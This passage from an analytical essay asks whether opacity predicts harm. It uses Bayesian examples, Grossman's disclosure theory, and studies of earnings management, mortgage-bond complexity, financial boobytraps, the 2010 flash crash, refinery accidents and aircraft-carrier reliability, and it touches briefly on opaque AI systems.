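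But experts also overrate how well they understand things. Researchers have found this illusion of explanatory depth in experts, novices and children. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have it about their own theories. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

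Suppose overconfidence halves the number of failures that the experts in the example admit to, so that they report failing on 30% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so an admission of failure is as strong a sign of danger as before. But they now claim to understand 35 of the dangerous systems instead of 20, along with 855 of the safe ones. The chance of danger when they say they understand a system rises from 2.6% to 3.9%, which makes their reassurance less reliable. An inspector can guard against overconfidence by asking the experts to explain the system step by step, as Rozenblit and Keil did, or to predict what it will do.

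An expert's failure to understand a system also can't help us tell whether it is more dangerous than others in its group if experts understand none of them. This applies to large neural networks if nobody can fully explain any of them. The argument from powerful black boxes therefore has to compare neural networks with other technologies, which differ from them in many other ways.

### When silence is bad news

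The owner's refusal is a different kind of evidence because it is a choice. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) explains when buyers should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet.

His example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

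If buyers started out more trusting and assumed that an unlabelled box held 50 apples, the average, sellers with more than 50 would label their boxes. If all numbers of apples are equally common, the remaining unlabelled boxes would hold about 25 on average. Once buyers realised this, sellers with more than 25 would add labels too, and so on until only the empty boxes were unlabelled. Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman showed that it happens even with a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with before. Paul Milgrom gave a game-theoretic version of the argument at about the same time.

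A refusal to explain one of the 1,000 systems would prove it dangerous only if unravelling worked perfectly, so that every owner of a safe system explained it. Grossman's result depends on several conditions that real cases don't always meet.

A seller's silence is a sign of bad news only if buyers know that the seller has the information. A seller who never counted the apples has an innocent reason to keep quiet, so one who counted only three can pretend not to have counted. A company that can't say why its language model gave an answer is like the seller who never counted. But the company does know the results of its own safety tests, so its silence about those would be more worrying.

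The information also has to be easy to pass on and verify. Grossman mentions a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining the contribution fully might take four years of medical training, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is quick to say but hard to check. Explaining can also give away a trade secret. If such problems led 60% of the owners of safe systems to decline to explain, instead of 10%, a refusal would raise the chance of danger only to 6.6% (40 out of 610).

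Finally, buyers have to draw the right conclusion. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheap to own over its lifetime. A careful buyer would ask what the salesman has left off the chart, but many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal a number to another or hide it. These players revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback, so withheld information can be a bad sign even when the people it is withheld from don't react.

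When explaining a product's quality is impractical, Grossman suggests looking at the warranty. A lawyer who can't convey twenty years of cases to a client can say "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." A buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know how good the product is, and a seller who offers less gives the buyer reason to suspect a bad product. Warranties are useful for opaque systems because a company can promise to pay for damage without being able to explain how it would happen. But the company can't keep that promise if the damage exceeds what it can pay, so warranties help least with catastrophes.

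### Four claims about opacity

People who call opacity dangerous may mean that it makes harm more probable, widens the range of outcomes, delays detection and repair, or makes estimates of the risk less trustworthy. Any one of these could be true of a system without the others being true.

Even if opaque systems fail more often, opacity may not be the cause. They may also tend to be newer or larger, for example, and fail for those reasons. The owner's refusal in the example is evidence of danger but doesn't create it. A law that forced owners to explain their systems would reveal which ones were dangerous, but somebody would still have to fix them.

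Opacity can *widen the range of outcomes* without making the average outcome worse. Early users of aspirin did not know that it could help prevent heart attacks or that it could endanger children with flu. A wide range is tolerable for someone who can survive the worst outcomes. But if an unfamiliar painkiller might be fatal, a patient has a reason to prefer a familiar one that is equally good on average.

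Opacity can also *delay detection and repair*, which makes failures more damaging even if they are no more common. In another invented example, a company can choose between two payroll programs. Each has a 10% chance of developing a fault during the year that overpays staff by $10,000 a month until someone finds it. The company's accountants can follow one of the programs and would find the fault after two months, for a loss of $20,000. They can't follow the other and would take 14 months, for a loss of $140,000. The expected loss is therefore $2,000 for the clear program and $14,000 for the opaque one. For the expected losses to be equal, the opaque program's chance of a fault would have to be about 1.4%, a seventh of the clear program's.

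Figures on fraud fit this pattern. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases of people stealing from or cheating the organisations they work for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, and fraudsters tried to conceal the crime in all but 11% of them. The median loss was $40,000 when someone caught the fraud within six months, $100,000 when it took seven to 12 months, and $1.115 million when it took more than five years.

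Slow detection explains only part of this difference. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost about $20,700 a month, compared with eight months and $6,300 a month for frauds by ordinary employees. Senior people can probably both take more and hide it for longer. Still, a fraud costing $6,300 a month does about three times as much damage in 24 months as in eight.

Opacity can also make *estimates less trustworthy*. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the answer holds only if their argument is sound. Their theory or model could be wrong, or they could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

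P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an engineer calculates that a plant has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding. If one in 1,000 such calculations is flawed, and a plant with a flawed calculation has a one-in-10,000 chance of exploding, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in 10 million. That is a hundred times the engineer's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the engineer is wrong.

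Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable. But a flawed argument does not make a disaster likely, since the collider could be safe even if physicists were wrong about a step.

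Engineers who can't see inside a system can't check assumptions such as "these two pumps will not fail together", so their risk calculation is more likely to be flawed. When the estimated risk is tiny, correcting for this mostly raises it, because it has almost no room to fall. By contrast, an estimate of 40% could as easily be too high as too low.

### Arguing from ignorance

Critics sometimes accuse people who worry about opaque systems of arguing from ignorance. Logic textbooks have long treated this as a fallacy, with examples such as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the ghost argument with "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects", which can be quite reasonable. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*,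 had argued that the textbook examples are weak arguments but that their structure is not faulty.

The drug argument is stronger the harder people have looked for toxicity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new drugs are toxic, and a test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If the test catches 90% of the toxic drugs, 10 of them will pass along with 855 safe ones, so a drug that passes has a 1.2% chance of being toxic. If the test catches only 10%, 90 toxic drugs will pass, and the chance is 9.5%, hardly lower than the original 10%.

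In another example from Hahn and colleagues, someone organising a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". Smith is probably coming if everyone else has replied, but his silence means very little if nobody has.

An opaque system is often like a drug that has only had the poor test. Inspectors who can't follow a system are less likely to find its faults, so their failure to find any is less reassuring. Not understanding a system can therefore keep good test results from lowering anyone's estimate of danger, without necessarily raising it above where it started. I think this is the most defensible version of the worry about opacity, and it explains why the worry seems misplaced for the tin trade, whose long record has already provided much of the reassurance.

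Some people make the stronger claim that a system is probably dangerous because nobody has given a good argument that it is safe. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that the lack of a good argument for a claim can count against it. This holds if the claim is more likely to be true when more good arguments for it exist, and if people are more likely to have found one when there are more. But Eva and Hartmann warn that the same reasoning applies to the opposite claim. Someone who cites the lack of a good argument that a system is safe also has to consider the lack of a good argument that it is dangerous.

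The two gaps need not cancel out. A single disastrous failure can show that a system is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out failures in every situation that might arise. Many safe systems will therefore lack a good safety argument, so the lack of one is weak evidence of danger. Searching hard for failures with good tools and finding none is better evidence of safety.

### Caution without evidence of danger

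People insure their homes against fire even when they have no particular reason to expect one, because the loss would be ruinous and the insurance is cheap. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that, for public risks, the worse the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. It compares warnings about AI with those that the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues gave before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986.

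The case for caution is strongest when a disaster would be irreversible and people could learn something by waiting. Suppose a company can release a new system now or spend a year and $2 million examining it first. Similar systems have had a 1% chance of a hidden fault that does $1 billion of permanent damage, and the examination has a 50% chance of finding such a fault. Waiting saves an expected $5 million (1% × 50% × $1 billion), which is more than the examination costs, even though nothing suggests that this system is faulty.

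If someone could stop the damage after the first $20 million, waiting would save only $100,000, and the company should release the system and watch it closely. If the system is so opaque that the examination has only a 10% chance of finding the fault, waiting would save $1 million and would again not be worth the cost. But releasing the system would still carry an expected loss of $10 million, so the company should not release it at all if its benefits are smaller than that.

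These conclusions depend on the 1% figure, which came from similar systems. If people could make up the number, they could justify banning almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster, a problem that philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people should consider who is raising the concern, and that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The reply is fair, but it means that the case for caution about AI depends on those people having good reasons for their estimates, and that not understanding the systems is not enough by itself.

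Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies while a regulator is still studying a new drug gains nothing from its later approval, so the regulator has to weigh deaths from delay against deaths from the drug.

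## Whether opacity has predicted losses in finance

The example with 1,000 systems used invented percentages. Finance is one of the few fields where researchers can measure real ones, because companies and banks have to publish documents, and market prices later show who lost money.

### Accounts that hide bad news

In *Opaque financial reports, R2, and crash risk*, Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2009) asked whether companies with opaque accounts are more likely to have their share price suddenly collapse. According to Yamamoto, they studied US firms from 1991 to 2005. They measured opacity by *earnings management*, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or steadier than they were.

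Managers can do this because profit includes *accruals*, amounts a company has earned or owes but nobody has yet paid. If a firm makes a $10 million sale in December and the customer will pay in March, the sale counts towards that year's profit, and managers must estimate how much of the money the firm will collect. Researchers estimate what accruals would be normal for a similar firm and treat the rest as abnormal. They classify firms with large abnormal accruals as opaque.

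Hutton and her co-authors found that the shares of opaque firms crashed more often than those of other firms. They counted a week as a crash if a share's return, after allowing for the market, was more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average. If returns followed a bell curve, this would happen in one week in 1,000, or to about 5% of firms in a year.

*R-Squared Around the World* (Jin and Myers, 2006) explains this with a model. Suppose a company loses $3 million in each of five quarters. If outsiders can see the losses, the share price falls a little each quarter. If insiders absorb them, for example by taking less out of the company for themselves, the price holds until they stop, and then $15 million of bad news comes out at once. The company loses the same amount either way, but anyone who bought shares while the losses were hidden paid too much. Jin and Myers tested the model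 on all the major stock markets from 1990 to 2001 and found that measures of opacity helped explain how often large falls occurred.

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened audits and made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The link between opaque accounts and crashes seems to have faded afterwards. Hutton and colleagues suggest that companies were managing their earnings less, or that the new rules let them hide less. But their data end about three years after the Act, so the change could be partly due to chance.

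The main weakness is the measure of opacity. A fast-growing firm can have unusual accruals without hiding anything, and the result can depend on how researchers define "normal" accruals. *Opaque financial reports and R2* (Datta, Iskandar-Datta and Singh, 2014) re-examined another of the 2009 findings, that the shares of opaque firms move more closely with the market. That relationship varied over time and did not hold when abnormal accruals were estimated differently. The paper did not test the finding about crashes, but that finding relies on the same kind of estimate.

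### Mortgage bonds with long prospectuses

In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019) studied the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. A 2016 draft by Ghent and colleagues describes a sample of 2,050 deals from 1999 to 2007. Each deal divided a pool of home loans into several securities, for a total of 22,395.

A single index measured each deal's complexity by combining the number of securities, separate groups of loans, pages in the prospectus, pages describing the loans and pages describing who got paid when. The average deal had 16 securities and a 147-page prospectus. The most complex had 68 securities, 10 groups of loans and a 391-page prospectus.

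By August 2013, 37% of the securities initially rated AAA, the top rating, had defaulted. Among those issued in the same year, and after adjusting for differences such as deal size and where the homes were, a rise of one standard deviation in complexity went with a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher. That increase is 17% of the average rate (18% in the published version). Learning that a AAA security was one standard deviation more complex than average should have raised the odds of default from about 0.59 to 0.76, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which is modest evidence about any one bond. For securities with lower ratings, nearly all of which failed anyway, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

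Buyers did not receive higher interest for the extra risk of complex securities. Across all ratings, securities that were one standard deviation more complex yielded about 0.01 percentage points less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Buyers did demand about 0.14 percentage points more interest when the rating agencies disagreed about a security, and those securities were about five percentage points more likely to default.

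The evidence gives little support to two innocent explanations for complexity. The first is that banks need more elaborate protection to make safe securities out of risky loans, so complex deals might contain worse loans. But when Ghent and colleagues compared deals whose loans had similar foreclosure rates, the effect of complexity on AAA securities barely changed, from 6.2 points to 6.1. The second is that banks split the loans into groups to suit different customers, but the groups within a deal were much alike. Their borrowers' credit scores typically differed by about 7 points from the deal's average, while groups from different deals issued in the same year differed by about 21.

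Ghent and colleagues suspect that complicated payment rules let cash go to the riskier slices while the loans were still doing well, leaving less to protect the AAA securities later. Issuers usually owned the riskiest slice, so they would have gained from this. The result also held when comparing deals by the same bank, so it was not just due to bad banks writing long prospectuses.

But they have no direct evidence of what the banks intended, and their data cover a single housing crash. They also define default broadly, counting any loss of principal and any downgrade to near-default. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig added up the actual losses on a wider set of privately issued mortgage securities. The AAA-rated ones had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, so many of the AAA "defaults" probably cost their owners little.

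### Products for savers

Banks also sell complicated investments to households. A product might pay 8% a year unless one of three shares falls by more than 40%, in which case the saver gets back only what the worst share is worth. The bank advertises the 8%, which is called the *headline rate*. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) analysed the payoff formulas of 55,000 such products sold in Europe between 2002 and 2010, and measured each formula's complexity by its number of features.

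Products became more complex over the period, and the more complex ones offered higher headline rates and were riskier. In an earlier draft, Célérier and Vallée (2015) reported that complex products more often put savers at risk of losing their whole investment, earned the banks more and performed worse afterwards. Banks were also more inclined to issue them when interest rates were low, which is when an advertised 8% return looks most attractive.

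The poor performance is not conclusive by itself, because riskier products should do worse in a period that includes 2008, even if the bank priced them fairly. The banks' larger profits are more suspicious, though part of them could have paid for the extra design work. As with the mortgage bonds, the party that benefited from the complicated terms was the one that wrote them.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

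Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) show in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a seller could, in theory, hide bad loans so well that no buyer could find them, even with every document and the fastest computers. This differs from the opacity of a long prospectus, which a buyer might overcome just by reading more patiently.

In a simplified version, a bank puts 100,000 loans into 1,000 bundles of 100. Five percent of the loans are bad and always default. Each good loan has a 50% chance of defaulting, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. A bundle pays its buyer a fixed amount if no more than 60 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. The bank keeps whatever the loans earn beyond that.

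If the bank mixes the loans at random, about 55 of the 1,000 bundles fail. Suppose it instead puts 20 bad loans in each of 250 bundles and none in the others. A bundle with 20 bad loans fails about 46% of the time and one with none less than 2%, so about 127 bundles fail, more than twice as many with the same loans. Arora and colleagues call the rigged bundles a "boobytrap".

Buyers can see what kind of loan is in each bundle, such as loans to New Jersey borrowers in a certain range of credit scores, but only the bank knows which kinds are bad. Buyers could look for a group of loan types that appear together in some bundles more often than chance would explain. With 1,000 types, 50 of them bad, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible groups of 50. Computer scientists call this the *planted dense subgraph problem*. If you draw a dot for every loan type and every bundle, and a line wherever a bundle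 contains a type, the boobytrap is a set of dots with more lines between them than chance would explain.

Bundling is meant to protect buyers from a seller who knows more than they do, and in this model it does protect a buyer with unlimited computing power. But a real buyer, with limited computing power, can end up worse off than without bundling. The harm can be larger when the bank makes new bundles out of slices of old ones. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank cheated even after losing their money.

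There is no evidence that any bank did this. Arora and colleagues say that testing it on historical data would be difficult, partly because there is no public record of firms' trades in these products. Sellers also had much easier ways to take advantage of buyers, which did not require a hard mathematical problem. The shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* mentions Abacus, a 2007 Goldman Sachs deal. Regulators alleged that the bank had let a fund that was betting against the deal help choose the mortgages in it. The buyers, who did not know this, lost almost a billion dollars.

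The result is still useful because it shows that releasing all the data may not be enough. Arora and colleagues describe designs that would resist tampering in their simple setting. Another remedy would be to assign the loans to bundles by public lottery, so that buyers would not need to search for a booby trap.

### Does a faster algorithm help the buyer?

The result depends on an unproven assumption. For certain sizes of portfolio and boobytrap, Arora and colleagues assume that no *polynomial-time* algorithm can tell a rigged portfolio from a randomly mixed one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest form of the assumption consistent with what was known, and they accepted that better algorithms would reduce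 the losses a seller could cause.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, where n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time is about

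2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any positive c, but still much faster than any polynomial. For 1,000 variables, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 2¹⁰⁵⁰ steps, which is no better than trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

So the refutation does not contradict the assumption about boobytraps, which covers only buyers limited to polynomial time. In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably come close to finding the densest part of a network. The refutation removes the basis for that argument, though Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Manurangsi's argument was also about the hardest possible networks, whereas the boobytrap is in a mostly random one.

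A month before the refutation, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) still called it a "standard conjecture" that a close relative of the problem is hard when the hidden pattern is small enough. Researchers often support such conjectures by showing that a large family of tests, based on *low-degree polynomials*, fails to find the pattern. But *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a new paper titled "The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false". If that paper is right, these tests can fail even when a fast algorithm would succeed.

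### Banks as keepers of secrets

In *Banks as Secret Keepers*, however, Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström and Guillermo Ordoñez (2017) argue that banks have a good reason to be opaque. People use bank deposits as money, and money is convenient because its value doesn't depend on the latest news, so people can accept a payment without checking the bank's loans.

Suppose Anna deposits $100 in January and will need it back in June. The bank lends the money to a business that has an 80% chance of doing well. In December the business will repay $150 if it does well and $50 if it does badly. To pay Anna in June, the bank needs a new depositor, Ben. If nobody knows how the business is doing, the bank can offer Ben $112.50 in December if the business does well and $50 otherwise. That offer is worth $100 on average (80% × $112.50 + 20% × $50), so Ben deposits $100 and Anna gets her money.

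Anna is better off if nobody finds out in June how the business is doing. If everyone could see that it was failing, Ben would put in no more than $50, and Anna would lose half her savings. If they could see that it was thriving, she would still get only the $100 she was promised.

Ben could pay $12 to investigate the business. There is a 20% chance of the bad case, in which investigating would save him from losing $50, so it is worth $10 to him on average and he doesn't bother. The secret stays hidden as long as investigating costs more than $10.

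Now suppose a rumour raises the chance of failure to 30%. The loan is still worth $120 on average, easily enough to cover the deposit. But investigating is now worth $15, so Ben does it, and there is a 30% chance that he finds bad news and keeps his money. Other people who can't investigate may also stay away, because they worry about getting only the deposits that people like Ben have turned down. In this example, the change happens when the chance of failure passes 24%, so a bank that seems mostly fine at 23% can have trouble getting anyone to deposit money at 25%.

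The bank can keep Ben from investigating by paying Anna less. If it pays her $80, it needs only $80 from Ben. He can then lose at most $30, so investigating is worth only $9. Anna loses $20, but she is certain to get the $80.

### Ratings and the panic of 2007 and 2008

Investors who bought AAA mortgage securities treated them much as Ben treated his deposit. They did not investigate the loans because the rating agencies were supposed to have done so.

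The agencies had to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. Take 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior slice that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the slice has about a 0.08% chance of losing money. That chance rises to 6.6% if the true default rate is 15%, and it also rises if the loans depend on the same housing market. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a normal year, in which 8% of borrowers default, and a 5% chance of a slump, in which 48% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but the senior slice now has a 5% chance of losing money, about 60 times as high as with independent defaults. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows that small errors in such estimates are enough to make a AAA security default.

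Many investors and lenders thought a large national fall in house prices very unlikely. The issuers paid the rating agencies for their ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. The agencies used fairly simple simulations that would not have found anything like a boobytrap. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA slices it had rated in bundles of asset-backed securities, according to Coval and colleagues.

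In August 2007, after house prices had started falling, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value the American mortgage securities they held. Investors knew that some securities were bad but not which ones, so they became wary of nearly all of them.

Much of the panic took place among financial firms, which borrowed for short periods using securities as collateral. The difference between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan is called the *haircut*. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that the average haircut on complex securities rose from about zero in early 2007 to more than 40% in late 2008. At a 40% haircut, a bank with $10 billion of these securities can borrow only $6 billion against them and has to find the other $4 billion somewhere else. Banks that sold securities to raise the money pushed prices down further, which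 worried lenders even more.

The 2.3% average loss on AAA securities makes more sense in this light. Lenders could not separate the bonds that would lose a lot from the many that would lose little or nothing, and the panic did far more damage than those losses alone would suggest. (Lower-rated slices, and bundles built out of them, really did lose enormous sums.)

Dang and his co-authors explain well why the market was calm for so long and then collapsed so quickly. But a bank that nobody examines can also take on worse loans, so their theory does not show that banks and issuers should keep as many secrets as they like. Ghent and colleagues note that older theories of this kind explain why a deal would include some securities that nobody needs to investigate, but not why it needed 16 of them or why the more complex deals defaulted more.

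More information can also end a panic. In May 2009, American regulators published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest banks, including how much more capital each one needed, and confidence in the banks began to recover. The government had promised to supply the capital if private investors wouldn't, which probably helped people stay calm about the bad results. Likewise, Anna in the example would not mind Ben finding out about the business if somebody had guaranteed her $100.

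### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Almost five months later, staff of the two federal market regulators published a reconstruction of the events, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The selling program was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

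High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

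Many firms had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares because their systems had detected unusual prices. For some sell orders, the only bids left were for a cent or less, which nobody had expected to be used. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, but sales at a 50% discount were not cancelled.

The exchange that runs the E-mini market disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund. It said that the fund's contracts made up less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling, and that the fund sold more than half of them as prices were rising again. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program had mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers instead of pushing the price down, and blamed high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* (2017), a study of the exchange's records by Andrei Kirilenko and others,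 concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it.

In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. His large sell orders were meant to make other traders think prices were about to fall, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. On the day of the crash, his orders made up at least a fifth of the visible orders to sell the E-mini, but he switched off his program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. In a 2017 study of the exchange's order messages, Eric Aldrich and two co-authors thought the fund's sale in an already strained market explained the crash better than spoofing did.

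More than five years after the crash, experts still disagreed about how much each of these had contributed, although nearly every order was on record. Yet a five-second pause had stopped the fall in the E-mini even though no one knew the cause. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling without making the market easier to understand. Regulators soon introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

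### Chosen and inherent opacity

The best evidence that opacity predicts losses comes from cases where someone chose it or could have avoided it. Managers choose to manage earnings, and its link with crashes seems to have faded once the law made earnings management harder. Banks wrote the payment rules for mortgage bonds and the formulas for savers' products, and the same bank often sold simpler ones too. These cases fit the argument about sellers who keep quiet, except that buyers of mortgage bonds got a long prospectus.

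A seller who chooses to be opaque is not always hiding something bad, since a bank may keep quiet about its loans partly for its depositors' sake. Complexity can also be both chosen and necessary. Brunnermeier and Oehmke note that complex securities suffered especially badly in the crisis. But they warn against measuring complexity just by counting the layers between a security and its underlying assets, because ordinary shares in an investment bank would then be among the most complex securities.

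There is much less evidence on opacity that nobody chose. In the flash crash, the main difficulty was that thousands of programs were reacting to one another, which seems to have made prices fall faster and delayed the diagnosis. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, but one crash can't show whether investors lose more money over time in markets like this than in slower ones.

A proper test of inherent opacity would need investments that are hard to understand for reasons the seller does not control. Small drug companies awaiting clinical trial results are a good example, because their managers may know little more than their shareholders about whether the drug works. If such companies lost more than equally risky companies with clear prospects, inherent opacity would be a warning sign too. The studies of accounts, mortgage bonds and savers' products do not make this comparison,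 so they give little reason to avoid an investment merely because nobody understands it.

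## Whether opacity has predicted harm in industry, medicine and inherited techniques

In finance, the best evidence concerned deliberate opacity. People rarely design refineries, drugs or recipes to confuse anyone, so these are better places to look for harm from unintended opacity. The evidence is patchier, though. Wolf counted accidents at refineries, but the rest is mostly individual cases and some laboratory experiments with a wheel.

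### Counting accidents at refineries

Perrow's theory predicts more accidents in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Frederick Wolf tested it in a 2000 dissertation and in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Refineries suit the test because they do similar work with similar dangers.

Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At each junction, workers monitor quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. To calculate how many states the whole refinery could be in, he estimated the number of possible states for each quantity and multiplied these numbers together. If flow, pressure and temperature can each be low, normal or high, one junction has 27 possible states, two have 729, and ten have about 206 trillion. He judged coupling by the type of process, counting continuous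 processes as tightly coupled and batch processes as more loosely coupled.

A dissertation covered 36 refineries between 1992 and 1997. The complex and tightly coupled ones had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous materials, according to *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005).

This supports Perrow, but the index also rises with size. Suppose every junction has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, whatever happens elsewhere. A refinery with 200 junctions will average two leaks a year and one with 100 will average one, without any unexpected interactions. The result would be more convincing if complex refineries also had more leaks per junction.

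Wolf's index doesn't measure whether anyone understands the refinery, either. Sammarco studied the link between complexity and understanding in an experiment where 32 people operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system, with half starting on each. They rated the complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. So complexity can make a system more opaque to its operators, though the experiment had no accidents to count.

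*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a link between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself. For example, a refinery that can't afford a spare pump may have to keep running a faulty one.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related study of 70 refineries over the same years, found that resources were linked to injuries too. But capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly linked to either releases or injuries. This may be because refineries spend more after an accident, which would hide some of the benefit.

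### Ships that nobody knows in full

A rival group of researchers looked for complex, dangerous organisations that have few accidents, which they call *high-reliability organisations*. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that on American aircraft carriers "no one, on or off the ship" could know every task needed to keep the planes flying safely. Much of the knowledge was not written down, and almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months.

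A plane landing on a carrier catches a cable, and crews have to set four braking engines to suit the plane's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook out of the plane, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people listen in to check the settings, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flights without asking permission.

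In April 1987, the USS Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing, after about a million settings, with no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate a rate of about one in a million. The estimate depends partly on memory, and the Navy did not record errors that someone corrected in time, so it is hard to tell how often the checking prevented an accident.

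Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other risky activities, and that the researchers visited in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather. Carriers may therefore be more loosely coupled than they look. The researchers also picked organisations that had already done well, the same weakness as in Read's pencil example.

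*Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied parts of larger organisations, and that these parts need not be typical of the whole. The Enterprise, for example, had an excellent landing record but also ran aground on a rock off San Diego.

The carrier researchers claimed that nobody knows every task. Todd La Porte, one of the three, later wrote with Paula Consolini that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Both claims can be true if every task has somebody who understands it. In that case, the carriers are good evidence that an organisation can manage without anyone understanding the whole, but they can't show what happens when nobody understands some of the parts.

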